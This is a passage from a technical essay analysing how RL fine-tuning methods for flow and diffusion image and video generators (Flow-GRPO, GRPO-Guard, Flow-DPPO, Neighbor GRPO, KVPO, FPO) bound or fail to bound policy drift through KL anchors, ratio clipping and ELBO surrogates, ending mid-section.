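
$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_k \mathbb{E}_{x_k\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\|\mu_\theta(x_k)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(x_k)\|^2}{2s_k^2}\right].$$

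This is the path KL. Its expectation is over states that the current policy visits. Training code instead uses states from the policy that generated the batch, so the penalty is slightly out of date after the first update.

The final output is one part of the trajectory, and by the data processing inequality, discarding the other parts cannot increase the KL divergence. The KL between final outputs is therefore at most the path KL, and decoding the output into pixels cannot increase it either. So a path KL of 5 nats gives the same protection against rare outputs as 5 nats of ordinary KL. This holds when both policies use the same noisy sampler, with the same number of steps and the same noise schedule.

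### Switching to the deterministic sampler

Xue and colleagues train with noise but evaluate with ODE samplers. The path KL bound doesn't apply to the ODE samplers' outputs, because those outputs are not part of the noisy trajectory. The bound transfers only if the two samplers produce the same distribution.

They do so in the limit of small steps if $\hat n$ is the correct average noise at each state. More precisely, when the model's own finished outputs are mixed with fresh noise, the average of $n-c$ over all the mixtures that land on a given state must equal $v_\theta$ at that state. Pretraining fits the velocity to this average for the training data. RL rewards whatever velocities lead to high-scoring images and has no term that keeps them consistent with the model's new outputs.

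A change to the velocity can shift the ODE's output distribution without changing the noisy sampler's. Suppose the data are one-dimensional and standard normal, and the noisy sampler uses Flow-GRPO's schedule with a noise level of 0.7, the default in the scheduler code of verl-omni (2026). Suppose also that the velocity is changed so that the ODE's state moves up by 1 near $\tau=0.9$ and down by 0.58 near $\tau=0.1$. In the noisy sampler, the effect of the early push decays faster and the late push is amplified, so the two cancel and the output distribution doesn't change. Under the ODE they don't cancel, and the average output rises by 0.46 standard deviations, a KL divergence of 0.11 nats. Making both pushes ten times larger raises the divergence to about 11 nats, while the noisy sampler's output distribution still doesn't change.

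The reward cannot correct such a change because it only scores noisy outputs. A KL anchor on the path would discourage it. If each push takes place in a single step of length 0.1, even the smaller version has a path KL of about 50 nats. A developer who has dropped the anchor and only inspects training samples would not see the change.

The deterministic and noisy samplers agree only in the limit of small steps, so using ten coarse steps creates a further mismatch, even before RL. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that the samplers of Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO leave excess noise in the training images, which makes the rewards inaccurate. Xue and colleagues found that noise levels above 0.3 sometimes led to noisy images after training.

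In practice, average rewards do transfer to the deterministic sampler. Xue and colleagues evaluated Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an ODE sampler and found that its aesthetic score improved from 0.239 to 0.365. That is good evidence about typical images, but we can learn little from an average about rare ones, which an anchor is also supposed to limit.

### How small a step the theory requires

The noisy sampler does have a proper improvement guarantee. Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, adapt TRPO's bound to a chain with $K$ states, and therefore $K-1$ noisy steps, in which only the finished image earns a reward:

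$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi_{\text{old}})\ \ge\ L-2\xi(K-1)(K-2)\,D^2 .$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $L$ is a first-order estimate of the gain, $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward, and $D$ is the largest total variation between the old and new policies at any step and state. The penalty grows roughly with the square of the number of steps because a change at one step alters the states that all later steps start from.

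For $K=10$ the penalty is $144\,\xi D^2$. Keeping it below $0.1\,\xi$ requires $D$ to be at most about 0.026, which corresponds to 0.0022 nats of KL per step. $K$ counts states, so a sampler with ten noisy steps has $K=11$. This raises the penalty to $180\,\xi D^2$ and lowers the limit on $D$ to 0.024.

Even this is larger than the gain from a typical update. Wang and colleagues report a run in which Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.94 in 1,860 training steps, an average gain of 0.00017 per step. Certifying a gain of that size would require $D$ to be at most about 0.001.

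Ping and colleagues also give a penalty that grows only linearly with the number of steps: $4\xi$ times the expected sum of the steps' total variations. For large updates, it is smaller than the quadratic penalty. But the estimated gain $L$ is at most $2\xi$ times the same sum, so this version can limit the size of a loss but cannot guarantee an improvement.

### Why the ratio is a poor measure of distance

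PPO-style clipping tests the ratio only at the one next state the sampler drew, so it doesn't measure $D$. By the law from *λ-Controlled GRPO* given earlier, a step whose mean shifts by $\sqrt\lambda$ times the noise level has a log-ratio with variance $\lambda$ and mean $-\lambda/2$, which is exactly minus the step's KL divergence.

The spread of the ratios matters as much as their average. At a KL of 0.5 nats, about 61% of samples have ratios below 0.8 and 25% have ratios above 1.2. Ping and colleagues object that whether clipping acts on a sample depends largely on its random noise, even though the two policies are equally far apart for every sample.

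More ratios fall below the clipping range than above it, so clipping limits decreases in the probability of bad images more often than increases in the probability of good ones.

Wang and colleagues attribute this left shift to the Gaussian form of the steps, which they contrast with the discrete probabilities of language models. That explanation seems incomplete, because for any pair of policies, the mean log-ratio over the old policy's samples is the negative of a KL divergence, and the mean ratio is 1. Image generators differ in how the code computes the ratio.

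### What averaging does to the clipping range

SD3.5 generates a 512 by 512 pixel image in a compressed space of 65,536 numbers, arranged as 16 channels of 64 by 64. *λ-Controlled GRPO* notes that practical Flow-GRPO code averages the log-density over these numbers instead of summing it. The few-step methods described earlier also use an average. On verl-omni's *GRPO-Guard* page, the squared shift is also averaged over the channels and spatial positions.

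Xue and colleagues use a clipping range of 0.0001, as do the baselines of Wang and colleagues. This range applies to the log-ratio averaged over 65,536 terms, so the joint log-ratio can reach about 6.6 before clipping acts. A step can therefore become about 700 times as likely, compared with PPO's usual limit of 1.2 times.

Such a wide range almost disables the upper side of the clip. For a joint threshold of $c$, the probability that a fresh sample exceeds it is

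$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c+\lambda/2}{\sqrt\lambda}\right)\ \le\ 1-\Phi\big(\sqrt{2c}\big),$$

with equality at $\lambda=2c$. For $c=6.55$ this is 0.015%, however far the policy moves. Moving the policy further spreads the log-ratios out, but it also lowers their average, and the second effect eventually wins. With an ordinary upper limit of 1.2, the corresponding maximum is 27%.

The lower limit takes effect only when the step is large. Even when the total variation of the step reaches 0.76, about 29 times the 0.026 computed above, only 5% of fresh samples fall below the limit. These figures assume that the samples were not used in the update. Ratios can be higher on the training batch, because the update moves the policy toward that batch's high-scoring samples.

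Measurements by Wang and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. With Flow-GRPO's clipping, no ratio exceeded the upper limit at any step, and ratios fell below the lower limit in large numbers only at the last step, where the noise is smallest.

Averaging the log-ratio over coordinates also makes large policy changes look small in training logs. In a test on a very small model, *λ-Controlled GRPO* reports an average log-ratio of −0.0027 at the last step. The effective sample size, which measures how many samples still carry useful weight after reweighting, is above 99.999% of the batch. The paper tracks two versions of $\lambda$, one divided by the dimension and one by its square. They differ by a factor of about 16,400, which is the number of coordinates in the model, so the joint log-ratio averages about −44. With joint ratios as weights, the effective share of the samples would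 be roughly $e^{-89}$, which is practically zero.

An averaged clip can still be understood as a loose limit on distance, measured in units of the noise. Its lower limit of 0.9999 corresponds to an average shift of about 1.4% of the noise level in each number, which may well be too small to see. The clip mostly restrains updates from outputs with negative advantages.

### Replacing the clip

GRPO-Guard adds the KL term $\lambda/2$ back to the log-ratio, making its average zero, then multiplies by the noise level $s$. The result is the inner product of the shift in the mean with the random noise. GRPO-Guard also reweights the steps, because gradients in Flow-GRPO differ by a factor of about 20 between steps. The method reduces this factor to about 2.5.

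They tested it on SD3.5 with Flow-GRPO and on FLUX with DanceGRPO, without a KL anchor. The quality score in the table combines ratings from three image-quality models not used in training, scaled so that the untrained generator scores 1.

| Generator and training reward | Reward, original clip | Reward, GRPO-Guard | Quality, original clip | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
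| SD3.5, text rendering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD3.5, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX, text rendering | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard's quality is higher in every row at about the same reward. It isn't clear how much of this comes from recentring the ratio, because GRPO-Guard also used a lower learning rate (0.0001 or 0.0002, against 0.0003) and a clipping range of 0.000002 in most runs. An ablation on text rendering does suggest that recentring alone slows the loss of quality. On SD3.5 with GenEval, quality still ended 11% below the untrained model's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a better clip cannot fix errors in the reward model.

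Multiplying by $s$ also makes GRPO-Guard's clip a noisy limit on how far the mean of a step moves, so the KL divergence it permits depends on the noise schedule. With 65,536 numbers, a clip range of 0.000002 acts on about a third of fresh samples once the mean has moved by 0.13 in straight-line distance, whatever the noise level. That move is a KL divergence of 0.2 nats if $s=0.2$ and 21 nats if $s=0.02$.

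*λ-Controlled GRPO* computes $\lambda$ from the means that the sampler already produces. It recentres the log-ratio and rescales it so that its standard deviation equals the clipping range, which is 0.2 in the text-rendering runs. Once the policy has moved appreciably, the rescaled ratio has nearly the same distribution however far the policy has moved, so clipping it cannot limit that distance. A separate weight limits the distance by reducing a step's gradient when the step's averaged $\lambda$ exceeds a budget.

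The budget is loose when measured as exact KL. In the text-rendering runs, it is set to retain 95% of the effective samples, which gives an averaged $\lambda$ of 0.0103. For 65,536 numbers, this allows 336 nats of KL in a single step. The measured $\lambda$ was much lower, at 0.000332, but this still gives about 11 nats per late step and a total variation of 0.98, even though each number had moved by only about 2% of the noise level.

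Despite this, the method performed somewhat better than GRPO-Guard's normalization on SD3.5. On 762 unseen prompts, it rendered the requested text exactly in 14.4% of images, compared with 13.0% for GRPO-Guard's normalization. In a separate experiment that used PickScore as the reward, it won on 61% of prompts. On FLUX, it tied with plain Flow-GRPO on PickScore, and the differences in text rendering and GenEval were within the margin of error. The experiments were small or used a single seed. The share of clipped samples on FLUX fell from at least 96% under Flow-GRPO to at most 10%, but the two methods clip different ratios, so the drop is weak evidence that the policy moved less.

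Flow-DPPO, by Ping and colleagues, replaces ratio clipping with a threshold on KL divergence. The KL divergence of a Gaussian step depends only on the two means, which training already computes. The method blocks a sample's update when that KL exceeds the threshold and the update would push the sample's ratio further from 1. It always allows updates that would bring the ratio back toward 1, and training collapsed when Ping and colleagues removed this exception.

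The table shows results for training on several rewards at once. GenEval2 is a harder successor to GenEval, and the PickScore column uses prompts from outside the training task.

| Generator | Method | GenEval2 | PickScore, other prompts | Reported KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 | Flow-GRPO | 39.9 | 22.07 | 0.00381 |
| SD3.5 | GRPO-Guard | 47.8 | 22.32 | 0.00333 |
| SD3.5 | Flow-DPPO | 48.1 | 22.58 | 0.00249 |
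| FLUX.2 | Flow-GRPO | 46.8 | 22.62 | 0.00079 |
| FLUX.2 | GRPO-Guard | 49.0 | 21.99 | 0.00101 |
| FLUX.2 | Flow-DPPO | 57.7 | 22.90 | 0.00049 |

Flow-DPPO achieved the highest rewards with the least drift here. It also kept improving with two rounds of updates per batch, while Flow-GRPO stalled or got worse. But with a different noise schedule and GenEval2 as the only reward, Flow-DPPO drifted more than ordinary clipping on FLUX.2, with a KL of 0.00068 compared to 0.00024.

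Of these methods, this one is closest to the trust region in the theory. Training with a threshold of 0.0000001 was slower at first than with 0.00001, but it was more stable and ended slightly better. If these thresholds apply to averages over 65,536 numbers, they correspond to total variations of about 0.05 and 0.43, so the smaller threshold, which did better, is also the one near the range where the improvement bound is informative.

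Flow-DPPO still doesn't enforce the bound, which concerns the largest change at any state. It checks only the states in the batch, and only before each update. The test of whether an update moves the policy outward is a heuristic, according to Ping and colleagues. Their pseudocode also omits the division by $2s^2$ that appears in their text. Without it, the threshold would limit squared distance instead of KL.

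A better trust region doesn't replace the anchor. If the reported KL values are averages over the coordinates, Flow-DPPO's 0.00249 on SD3.5 corresponds to a joint KL of about 163 nats from the reference. With a path KL that large, the event bound does not limit how often the policy produces an image that the reference would produce once in a million draws.

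## What is limited when the ratio is a softmax over distances?

Adding noise to the sampler yields a likelihood ratio, but developers usually don't deploy the noisy sampler. *Neighbor GRPO* trains with the deterministic sampler instead and builds its ratio from distances between outputs. Its rewards are therefore computed on the kind of image that users will receive. However, the ratio is sensitive to only a few of the directions in which an image can change.

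### How Neighbor GRPO builds a ratio

One round of training on a prompt has five steps:

1. Draw a starting noise $\epsilon^*$ and mix it with fresh noise $\delta_i$ to make $G$ similar starting points, $\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\epsilon^*+\kappa\,\delta_i$.
2. Run the old policy's ODE from each starting point, store the states along the way, and score the finished images. These are the candidates.
3. Pick one candidate, $k$, as the anchor. Advance its stored state by a single sampling step with the current weights, and call the result $a$.
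4. Compare $a$ with the candidates' stored states at that step, $x_1,\dots,x_G$, and turn the distances into probabilities with a softmax.
5. Divide each probability by its value for an unchanged anchor, and clip the quotient as PPO clips the likelihood ratio.

In symbols,

$$p_i(a)=\frac{e^{-\|x_i-a\|^2/T}}{\sum_j e^{-\|x_j-a\|^2/T}},\qquad \rho_i=\frac{p_i(a)}{p_i(x_k)},$$

where the temperature $T$ is 1 in *Neighbor GRPO*. The mixing in the first step keeps every starting point a standard normal draw, so each candidate on its own is an ordinary sample from the old ODE. The probability $p_i$ describes an imaginary jump from the anchor to candidate $i$, which the sampler never makes. Raising $p_i$ pulls the anchor toward a candidate with a positive advantage, and lowering it pushes the anchor away from a bad one. One network pass for the anchor gives the ratios of all the candidates, whereas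 noise-based methods need a pass for each.

The KL term in the written objective compares the new policy with the old one, so it is a trust region, not an anchor. *Neighbor GRPO* notes that recent methods drop even this term, on the grounds that a clipping range as small as 0.0001 keeps the policy close. When code averages over an image's numbers, as described earlier, that range still lets a noisy step become about 700 times as likely. The pseudocode builds its objective from advantages and ratios alone, with no frozen reference.

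### Results on FLUX

The main experiment trained FLUX for 300 iterations on three learned preference models at once: HPSv2.1, PickScore and ImageReward. The table compares the fastest version, which uses eight sampling steps, with published checkpoints of DanceGRPO and *MixGRPO* (2025). MixGRPO adds noise only within a moving window of steps. CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Measure | Untrained FLUX | DanceGRPO | MixGRPO | Neighbor GRPO |
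|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.310 | 0.371 | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| PickScore | 0.227 | 0.231 | 0.235 | 0.234 |
| ImageReward | 1.131 | 1.306 | 1.604 | 1.640 |
| CLIP | 0.389 | 0.364 | 0.382 | 0.391 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.211 | 3.156 | 3.257 | 3.334 |
| Seconds per iteration | – | 238 | 238 | 45 |

Neighbor GRPO matches the others on the training rewards, does better on the two measures not used in training, and takes a fifth of the time. In a study with 46 participants, its images won 72% and 61% of comparisons against the two baselines.

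With training on HPSv2.1 alone, the reward reached 0.379, but CLIP fell to 0.368 and UnifiedReward to 3.132, both below the untrained model. The noise-based methods showed the same decline, so this is weak evidence against the softmax itself, but it does show that clipping the softmax ratio doesn't prevent overoptimisation.

*Neighbor GRPO* partly addresses the problem by dividing the advantages by $(\sum_i|A_i|^q)^{1/q}$ with $q=0.8$. Late in training, the images in a group earn similar rewards, but GRPO's normalisation still gives them full weight, and portraits drift toward a generic average face. With the rescaling, a group of 12 candidates that splits evenly into good and bad gets about half the weight of a group in which one image stands out. UnifiedReward rose from 3.132 to 3.166, and HPSv2.1 fell from 0.379 to 0.372. The rescaling reduces the effect of an uninformative reward but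 does not limit drift.

### Directions that leave every ratio at 1

To find what clipping can respond to, compare the probabilities of two candidates. The squared length of $a$ appears in both distances and cancels:

$$\log\frac{p_i(a)}{p_j(a)}=\frac{2\,a\cdot(x_i-x_j)+\|x_j\|^2-\|x_i\|^2}{T}.$$

The probabilities depend on the anchor only through its projections onto the differences between candidates. With $G$ candidates, these differences span at most $G-1$ dimensions. If an update moves the anchor perpendicular to all of them, every probability stays the same and every ratio is exactly 1, however far the anchor moves.

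Neighbor GRPO uses 12 candidates, so its ratios depend on movement in at most 11 directions. FLUX compresses images to an eighth of their width and height (*Your Latent Mask is Wrong*, 2025) and has 16 channels (*Demystifying Flux Architecture*, 2025). *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) lists a resolution of 720 by 720 pixels for DanceGRPO and MixGRPO. At that resolution, a compressed image has 90 × 90 × 16 = 129,600 values, which leaves at least 129,589 blind directions, in which movement has no effect on the ratios.

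A noisy sampler doesn't have this gap. If an update shifts the mean of a Gaussian step by $u$, the log-ratio contains the term $-\|u\|^2/(2s^2)$, where $s$ is the noise level. The magnitude of this term grows with movement in any direction. Normalising the softmax removes the corresponding term.

Three candidates in three dimensions are enough to show the effect. Candidate A, the anchor, is at $(0,0,0)$, B is at $(1,0,0)$, C is at $(0,1,0)$, and $T=1$. Their starting probabilities are 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212.

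| New position of the anchor | Distance moved | Ratio for A | Ratio for B | Ratio for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.955 | 1.167 | 0.955 |
| (0.1, 0, 1) | 1.005 | 0.955 | 1.167 | 0.955 |
| (0, 0, 5) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moving the anchor 0.1 toward B changes B's ratio by 17%, but moving it 5 along the third axis, far from all three candidates, leaves their ratios unchanged.

### Does training push in the blind directions?

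A defender can reply that the loss never asks for such a move. The gradient of $\log p_i$ with respect to the anchor is

$$\nabla_a\log p_i(a)=\frac2T\Big(x_i-\sum_j p_j(a)\,x_j\Big),$$

which is again a combination of differences between candidates. If training could adjust the output directly, the anchor would stay within the 11 directions that clipping monitors.

An image-editing experiment offers some support. In *Region-Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization for Flow-Based Image Editing*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) adapted Neighbor GRPO to a task where the model should change one region and preserve the background. When they varied the starting noise everywhere, background fidelity to the original fell from 24.59 to 24.38 decibels. When they varied it mainly inside the region to edit, so that candidates had nearly the same background, fidelity rose to 24.95. The loss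 seems to disturb an image less where the candidates agree. But the second run also weighted distances by region, because plain distances tend to reflect mostly the background, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the noise varied.

The reply fails in general because training adjusts weights, and all outputs share them. Let $g$ be the gradient at the anchor, and let $J_a$ and $J_b$ hold the derivatives of the anchor and of some other output $b$ with respect to the weights. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ moves the other output by approximately

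$$\Delta b\approx\eta\,J_bJ_a^\top g.$$

This vector need not lie in the span of the candidates' differences. Even the anchor's own movement, $\eta J_aJ_a^\top g$, usually has a component outside that span. Outputs for other prompts also move, and their ratios enter the loss only if those prompts are in the batch.

Suppose the three-candidate generator has a single adjustable weight, and raising it moves the anchor ten units along the third axis for every unit along the first. Rewarding B then produces the move in the table's second row, with the same ratios as a move toward B alone. With PPO's clipping range of 0.2, the objective goes flat once the first coordinate reaches 0.12, by which point the third coordinate has moved by 1.2.

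This matters for Neighbor GRPO because its pseudocode updates the weights after each anchor. The first anchor's update has therefore already moved the policy when the second anchor's ratio is computed. The update changes shared weights, so there is no reason to expect the movement to lie in the directions that the ratio measures. The ratio also covers only one sampling step from a stored state, whereas the deployed sampler accumulates changes over the whole path.

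### A fixed temperature and a changing group

In the directions that affect the ratio, the temperature sets how tight the clip is. A softmax with temperature $T$ corresponds to a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth $\sqrt{T/2}$, so $T=1$ gives a bandwidth of 0.71. Ouyang and colleagues divide the squared distance by 2, which makes the bandwidth 1. *Supplementary Materials of Neighbor GRPO* explains that the method omits a temperature because distances between different candidates are "empirically large enough".

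They are very large. With the recommended mixing strength of $\kappa=0.3$, two starting points for a 720-pixel FLUX image differ by a squared distance of about $2\kappa^2\times129{,}600\approx23{,}300$. Early in sampling, before the flow has changed these distances much, the anchor's own candidate has a probability of almost exactly 1 and each of the others about $e^{-23{,}300}$. The ratios still exist if the code works with logarithms, and for every candidate other than the anchor's own they reduce to

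$$\log\rho_i\approx 2\,u\cdot(x_i-x_k),$$

where $u$ is the anchor's movement. The candidates are about 153 apart, so moving the anchor by 0.0006 straight toward one of them raises its ratio to 1.2. That is a change of under two millionths in each number of the image.

Averaging the squared distance over the image's numbers has the opposite effect. The distance between candidates becomes 0.18, and the softmax is almost flat, with a probability of 0.098 for the anchor and 0.082 for each of the others. Moving the anchor onto another candidate raises that candidate's ratio to only 1.197, which is still inside PPO's clipping range. Depending on how the code scales the distance, the same clipping range can therefore block an invisible change or allow one image to replace another, and neither scaling limits the blind directions.

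A very sharp softmax also magnifies numerical differences. Neighbor GRPO generates candidates with a fast multi-step solver but recomputes the anchor with a simpler one-step rule. The two methods can give slightly different results for the same weights, so the ratio may differ from 1 before any update. At the distances above, a discrepancy of 0.0006 toward a candidate is enough to reach the limit.

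Each candidate's ratio also depends on the other candidates. If C had been at $(0,0,1)$ in the example, moving the anchor 5 units along the third axis would have raised C's ratio to 4.7. Candidates in new groups differ in new directions, so many rounds of training together cover far more than 11 directions. But the old policy also changes each round, so movement that doesn't affect one group's ratios becomes part of the next round's starting point. A feature that all candidates share, such as a uniform style, may hardly show up in the differences between candidates in any group.

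### Evidence from removing the clip

*AR-CoPO* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to Self-Forcing, a few-step generator that produces video in consecutive chunks. Noise added midway through sampling barely affects Self-Forcing's output, so noise-based GRPO could not improve the reward. *AR-CoPO* instead varies the starting noise of one randomly chosen chunk and adds an adjustable temperature.

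In one set of runs, the only reward was text alignment, which is how well the video matches the prompt. Some of these runs drew new candidates from the current policy each round, and others reused candidates from the original model throughout. VBench is a separate benchmark of video quality.

| Training run | VBench total | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.15 | 1.68 | 2.28 |
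| Fresh candidates, clipped | 79.26 | 0.25 | 2.63 |
| Original model's candidates, clipped | 82.45 | 1.60 | 2.30 |
| Original model's candidates, unclipped | 67.99 | −0.15 | 2.16 |

Removing clipping ruined the model. He et al. attribute clipping's benefit to the trust region around the original model. With stored candidates, the comparison policy never changes, so the clip limits total drift, at least in the directions those candidates span. With fresh candidates, the limit resets every round, and motion quality collapsed while the reward rose. The run that kept its quality improved text alignment by only 0.02, so part of the protection probably comes from learning very little.

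### The softmax as approximate Bayesian computation

The supplement to Neighbor GRPO derives the softmax from Bayes' rule, in what amounts to a small approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) problem. The goal is to infer which of the $G$ candidates the anchor came from. Each candidate has a prior probability of $1/G$, and a Gaussian kernel scores how well it matches the observed anchor. The resulting posterior probability of candidate $i$ is $p_i(a)$.

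This problem differs from estimating a policy's likelihood. The kernel likelihood described earlier measures how probable a fixed output is under different weights. Here the weights change the observation, and the ratio compares two posteriors over 12 candidates.

Several conditions of ABC theory do not hold here. Wilkinson's exactness result requires the observation to contain noise from the kernel, but an unchanged anchor is identical to one candidate. The concentration results of Legramanti and colleagues require a growing number of independent observations from a fixed distribution, but the group stays at 12, its members share most of their starting noise, and the old policy changes between rounds.

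The most damaging difference is the normalisation. The softmax divides by $\sum_j K(a-x_j)$, where $K$ is the kernel. Up to a constant, this sum estimates the density of the old policy's noised outputs at the anchor $a$, so it indicates whether the anchor still resembles anything the old policy would produce. When the anchor in the example moves 5 units up the third axis, the sum shrinks by a factor of $e^{25}$, about 70 billion. Rejection ABC with a modest tolerance would then accept no candidates, but the softmax rescales the weights to add up to 1 and returns the same probabilities as before. Adding a "none of these" option with a fixed weight to the softmax would preserve the information, because that option's probability would rise as the anchor moved away from the group.

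The ratio isn't a proper importance weight either. An importance weight corrects an average over candidates drawn from the old probabilities, and drawing from those would select the anchor's own candidate almost every time. Neighbor GRPO instead weights all 12 candidates equally, so the ratio serves to contrast good candidates with bad ones.

The supplement also argues that the surrogate approximately preserves the ODE's output distribution. If a state jumps to a nearby reachable state with Gaussian probability, the distribution of states stays the same as the Gaussian's width approaches zero. But a bandwidth of 0.71 per coordinate is not narrow compared with starting noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Even if the surrogate preserved the distribution exactly, that would not limit drift, because the candidates come from the old weights, while the deployed sampler uses the new weights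 and makes no jumps.

### Velocities in place of distances

Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *KVPO*, object that a plain distance weights every number in an image or video equally. A flow stretches some directions and compresses others, so a change of the same size can be likely in one direction and implausible in another. They replace the distance between outputs with a mismatch between velocities.

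Their generators make a long video block by block and keep a memory of earlier frames. KVPO creates eight branches from the same starting noise by shuffling which older frames are in this memory. It records the states and velocities along each branch, restores the normal memory, and asks the current network to predict the velocities again at the same states. The energy of branch $i$ is the total squared mismatch:

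$$E_i=\sum_{\text{blocks, steps}}\frac{\|v_\theta-\hat v_i\|^2}{d},\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{-E_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-E_j/T}},$$

where $\hat v_i$ is the recorded velocity and $d$ the number of features. A low energy means that the network would tend to continue along that branch without the shuffled memory.

In tests on long videos, visual quality rose from 6.34 to 8.14 with this surrogate but fell to 6.02 with a distance between outputs. The comparison covers only one generator. Chen and Pan (2026) train with the same surrogate in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* and note that it "is not the literal flow likelihood".

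In the new surrogate, each branch has its own predicted velocities, so the squared terms no longer cancel, and a large movement in almost any direction raises some energy. But the softmax still depends only on the seven independent differences among the eight energies, so it ignores any change they all share. If an update raises every $E_i$ by 10, all eight probabilities stay the same. A network that has become worse at reproducing every branch by the same amount therefore has ratios of 1.

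KVPO includes an anchor that penalises the KL divergence between the eight branch probabilities under the current network and those under a frozen copy of the original. In the case just described, this divergence is zero if the frozen network's energies differ from one another by the same amounts, even when the two networks would generate very different videos. When the frozen network rates the branches about equally, the divergence cannot exceed roughly $\log 8\approx2.1$ nats, whatever probabilities the current network assigns. Because the branch probabilities are not computed from the generator's outputs, the data processing inequality doesn't give a bound on the KL between videos from this divergence.

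The anchor was nevertheless essential in practice.

| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 6.34 | 1.41 | −0.19 |
| 0 | 4.96 | 1.18 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 8.02 | 1.48 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 8.14 | 1.50 | −0.14 |
| 20 | 7.58 | 1.45 | −0.16 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse at $\beta=0$ to uncontrolled drift toward noisy high-reward branches. Their pseudocode suggests that clipping didn't stop this drift because the algorithm makes only one update per batch, so the clip never acts, as in the single-update GRPO runs described earlier. The anchor compares the current network with a frozen copy, so its penalty can grow over training whenever drift changes the relative energies of the branches.

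## What is limited when an evidence bound stands in for the likelihood?

An evidence lower bound (ELBO) is more closely tied to the likelihood than a softmax over distances, because it never exceeds the true log-likelihood. Developers use it to train robot policies, image generators and diffusion language models. But a trust region has to limit how much the log-likelihood changes, and the change in the ELBO can be very different. The ELBO can also fall because the bound has become looser, and training that lowers the ELBO of bad outputs rewards this loosening.

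### From a denoising loss to a ratio

The likelihood of an output $y$ adds up all the noisy paths $z$ that can lead to it. The ELBO uses a fixed noising process $q$, which starts from $y$ and gradually corrupts it, to propose paths. It then averages the logarithm of each path's weight instead of taking the logarithm of the average:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\Big[\log\frac{p_\theta(y,z)}{q(z\mid y)}\Big]=\log\pi_\theta(y)-D_\theta(y).$$

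The gap $D_\theta(y)$ is the KL divergence from $q(z\mid y)$ to the model's distribution over the paths that lead to $y$. It is zero only if the model's denoising exactly reverses the noising.

For continuous outputs the ELBO reduces to a denoising error. One adds noise $\epsilon$ to the output, asks the network to predict that noise, and measures the squared error:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(y)=-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\epsilon}\Big[-\frac{d\lambda}{d\tau}\,\|\hat\epsilon_\theta(y_\tau)-\epsilon\|^2\Big]+C,$$

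where $y_\tau$ is the output at noise level $\tau$, $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, and $C$ doesn't depend on the weights. Pretraining minimises much the same error, so the code already exists.

McAllister, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching Policy Gradients*, turn this error into a trust region. Their method, Flow Policy Optimization (FPO), has four steps:

1. Generate actions with any sampler and compute their advantages.
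2. For each action, store a few random pairs of noise level and noise, and record the old network's error on them.
3. Measure the current network's error on the same pairs.
4. Exponentiate the fall in the average error, and clip the result as PPO clips the likelihood ratio.

The constant $C$ cancels, so the surrogate ratio is

$$\tilde\rho(y)=\exp\big(\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(y)-\mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{old}}(y)\big).$$

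The calculation needs only the finished action, so the sampler can be deterministic. McAllister and colleagues trained flow policies from scratch on ten simulated control tasks and report results comparable to or better than PPO with Gaussian policies.

However, the bound may apply to the likelihood of a different sampler from the one deployed. The derivation assumes a noisy denoising process, and the ODE sampler matches it only if the network's velocities stay consistent with the model's own outputs. The ordinary flow-matching loss also weights the noise levels differently from the formula above. A loss with such weights corresponds to ELBOs for outputs with added Gaussian noise, by a result of Kingma and Gao that FPO relies on. The likelihood of these noisy outputs is much like the kernel likelihood in approximate Bayesian computation.

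### When the surrogate reads 1 and the true ratio is 7.4

Substituting the definition of the gap into the surrogate gives

$$\tilde\rho(y)=\rho(y)\,\exp\big(-[D_\theta(y)-D_{\text{old}}(y)]\big).$$

If the gap for some output grows by 2 nats, the surrogate ratio can equal 1 even though the output has become $e^2\approx7.4$ times as likely. The true ratio could then be anywhere from 5.9 to 8.9 while the surrogate stays within PPO's clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. If the gap shrinks by 2 nats and the surrogate equals 1, the output has lost 86% of its probability. Clipping the surrogate therefore bounds the true ratio only if something else bounds the change in the gap.

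McAllister and colleagues derive this decomposition. *RoboFFT* (2026), a later method for robot policies, uses the same kind of ratio and treats the gap as a correction. *GenPO++* (2026) notes that in the limiting case, an update changes only the gap and leaves the likelihood of the executed action unchanged.

A KL anchor that uses ELBOs has the same weakness. Averaging $\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta-\mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's outputs gives

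$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[D_\theta-D_{\text{ref}}\big].$$

If a policy's true KL from the reference is 10 nats, but the average gap between its log-likelihood and its evidence bound is 10 nats larger than the reference's, the estimated KL is zero. The event bound for rare outputs doesn't apply to a KL estimated this way.

### Why bad outputs widen the gap

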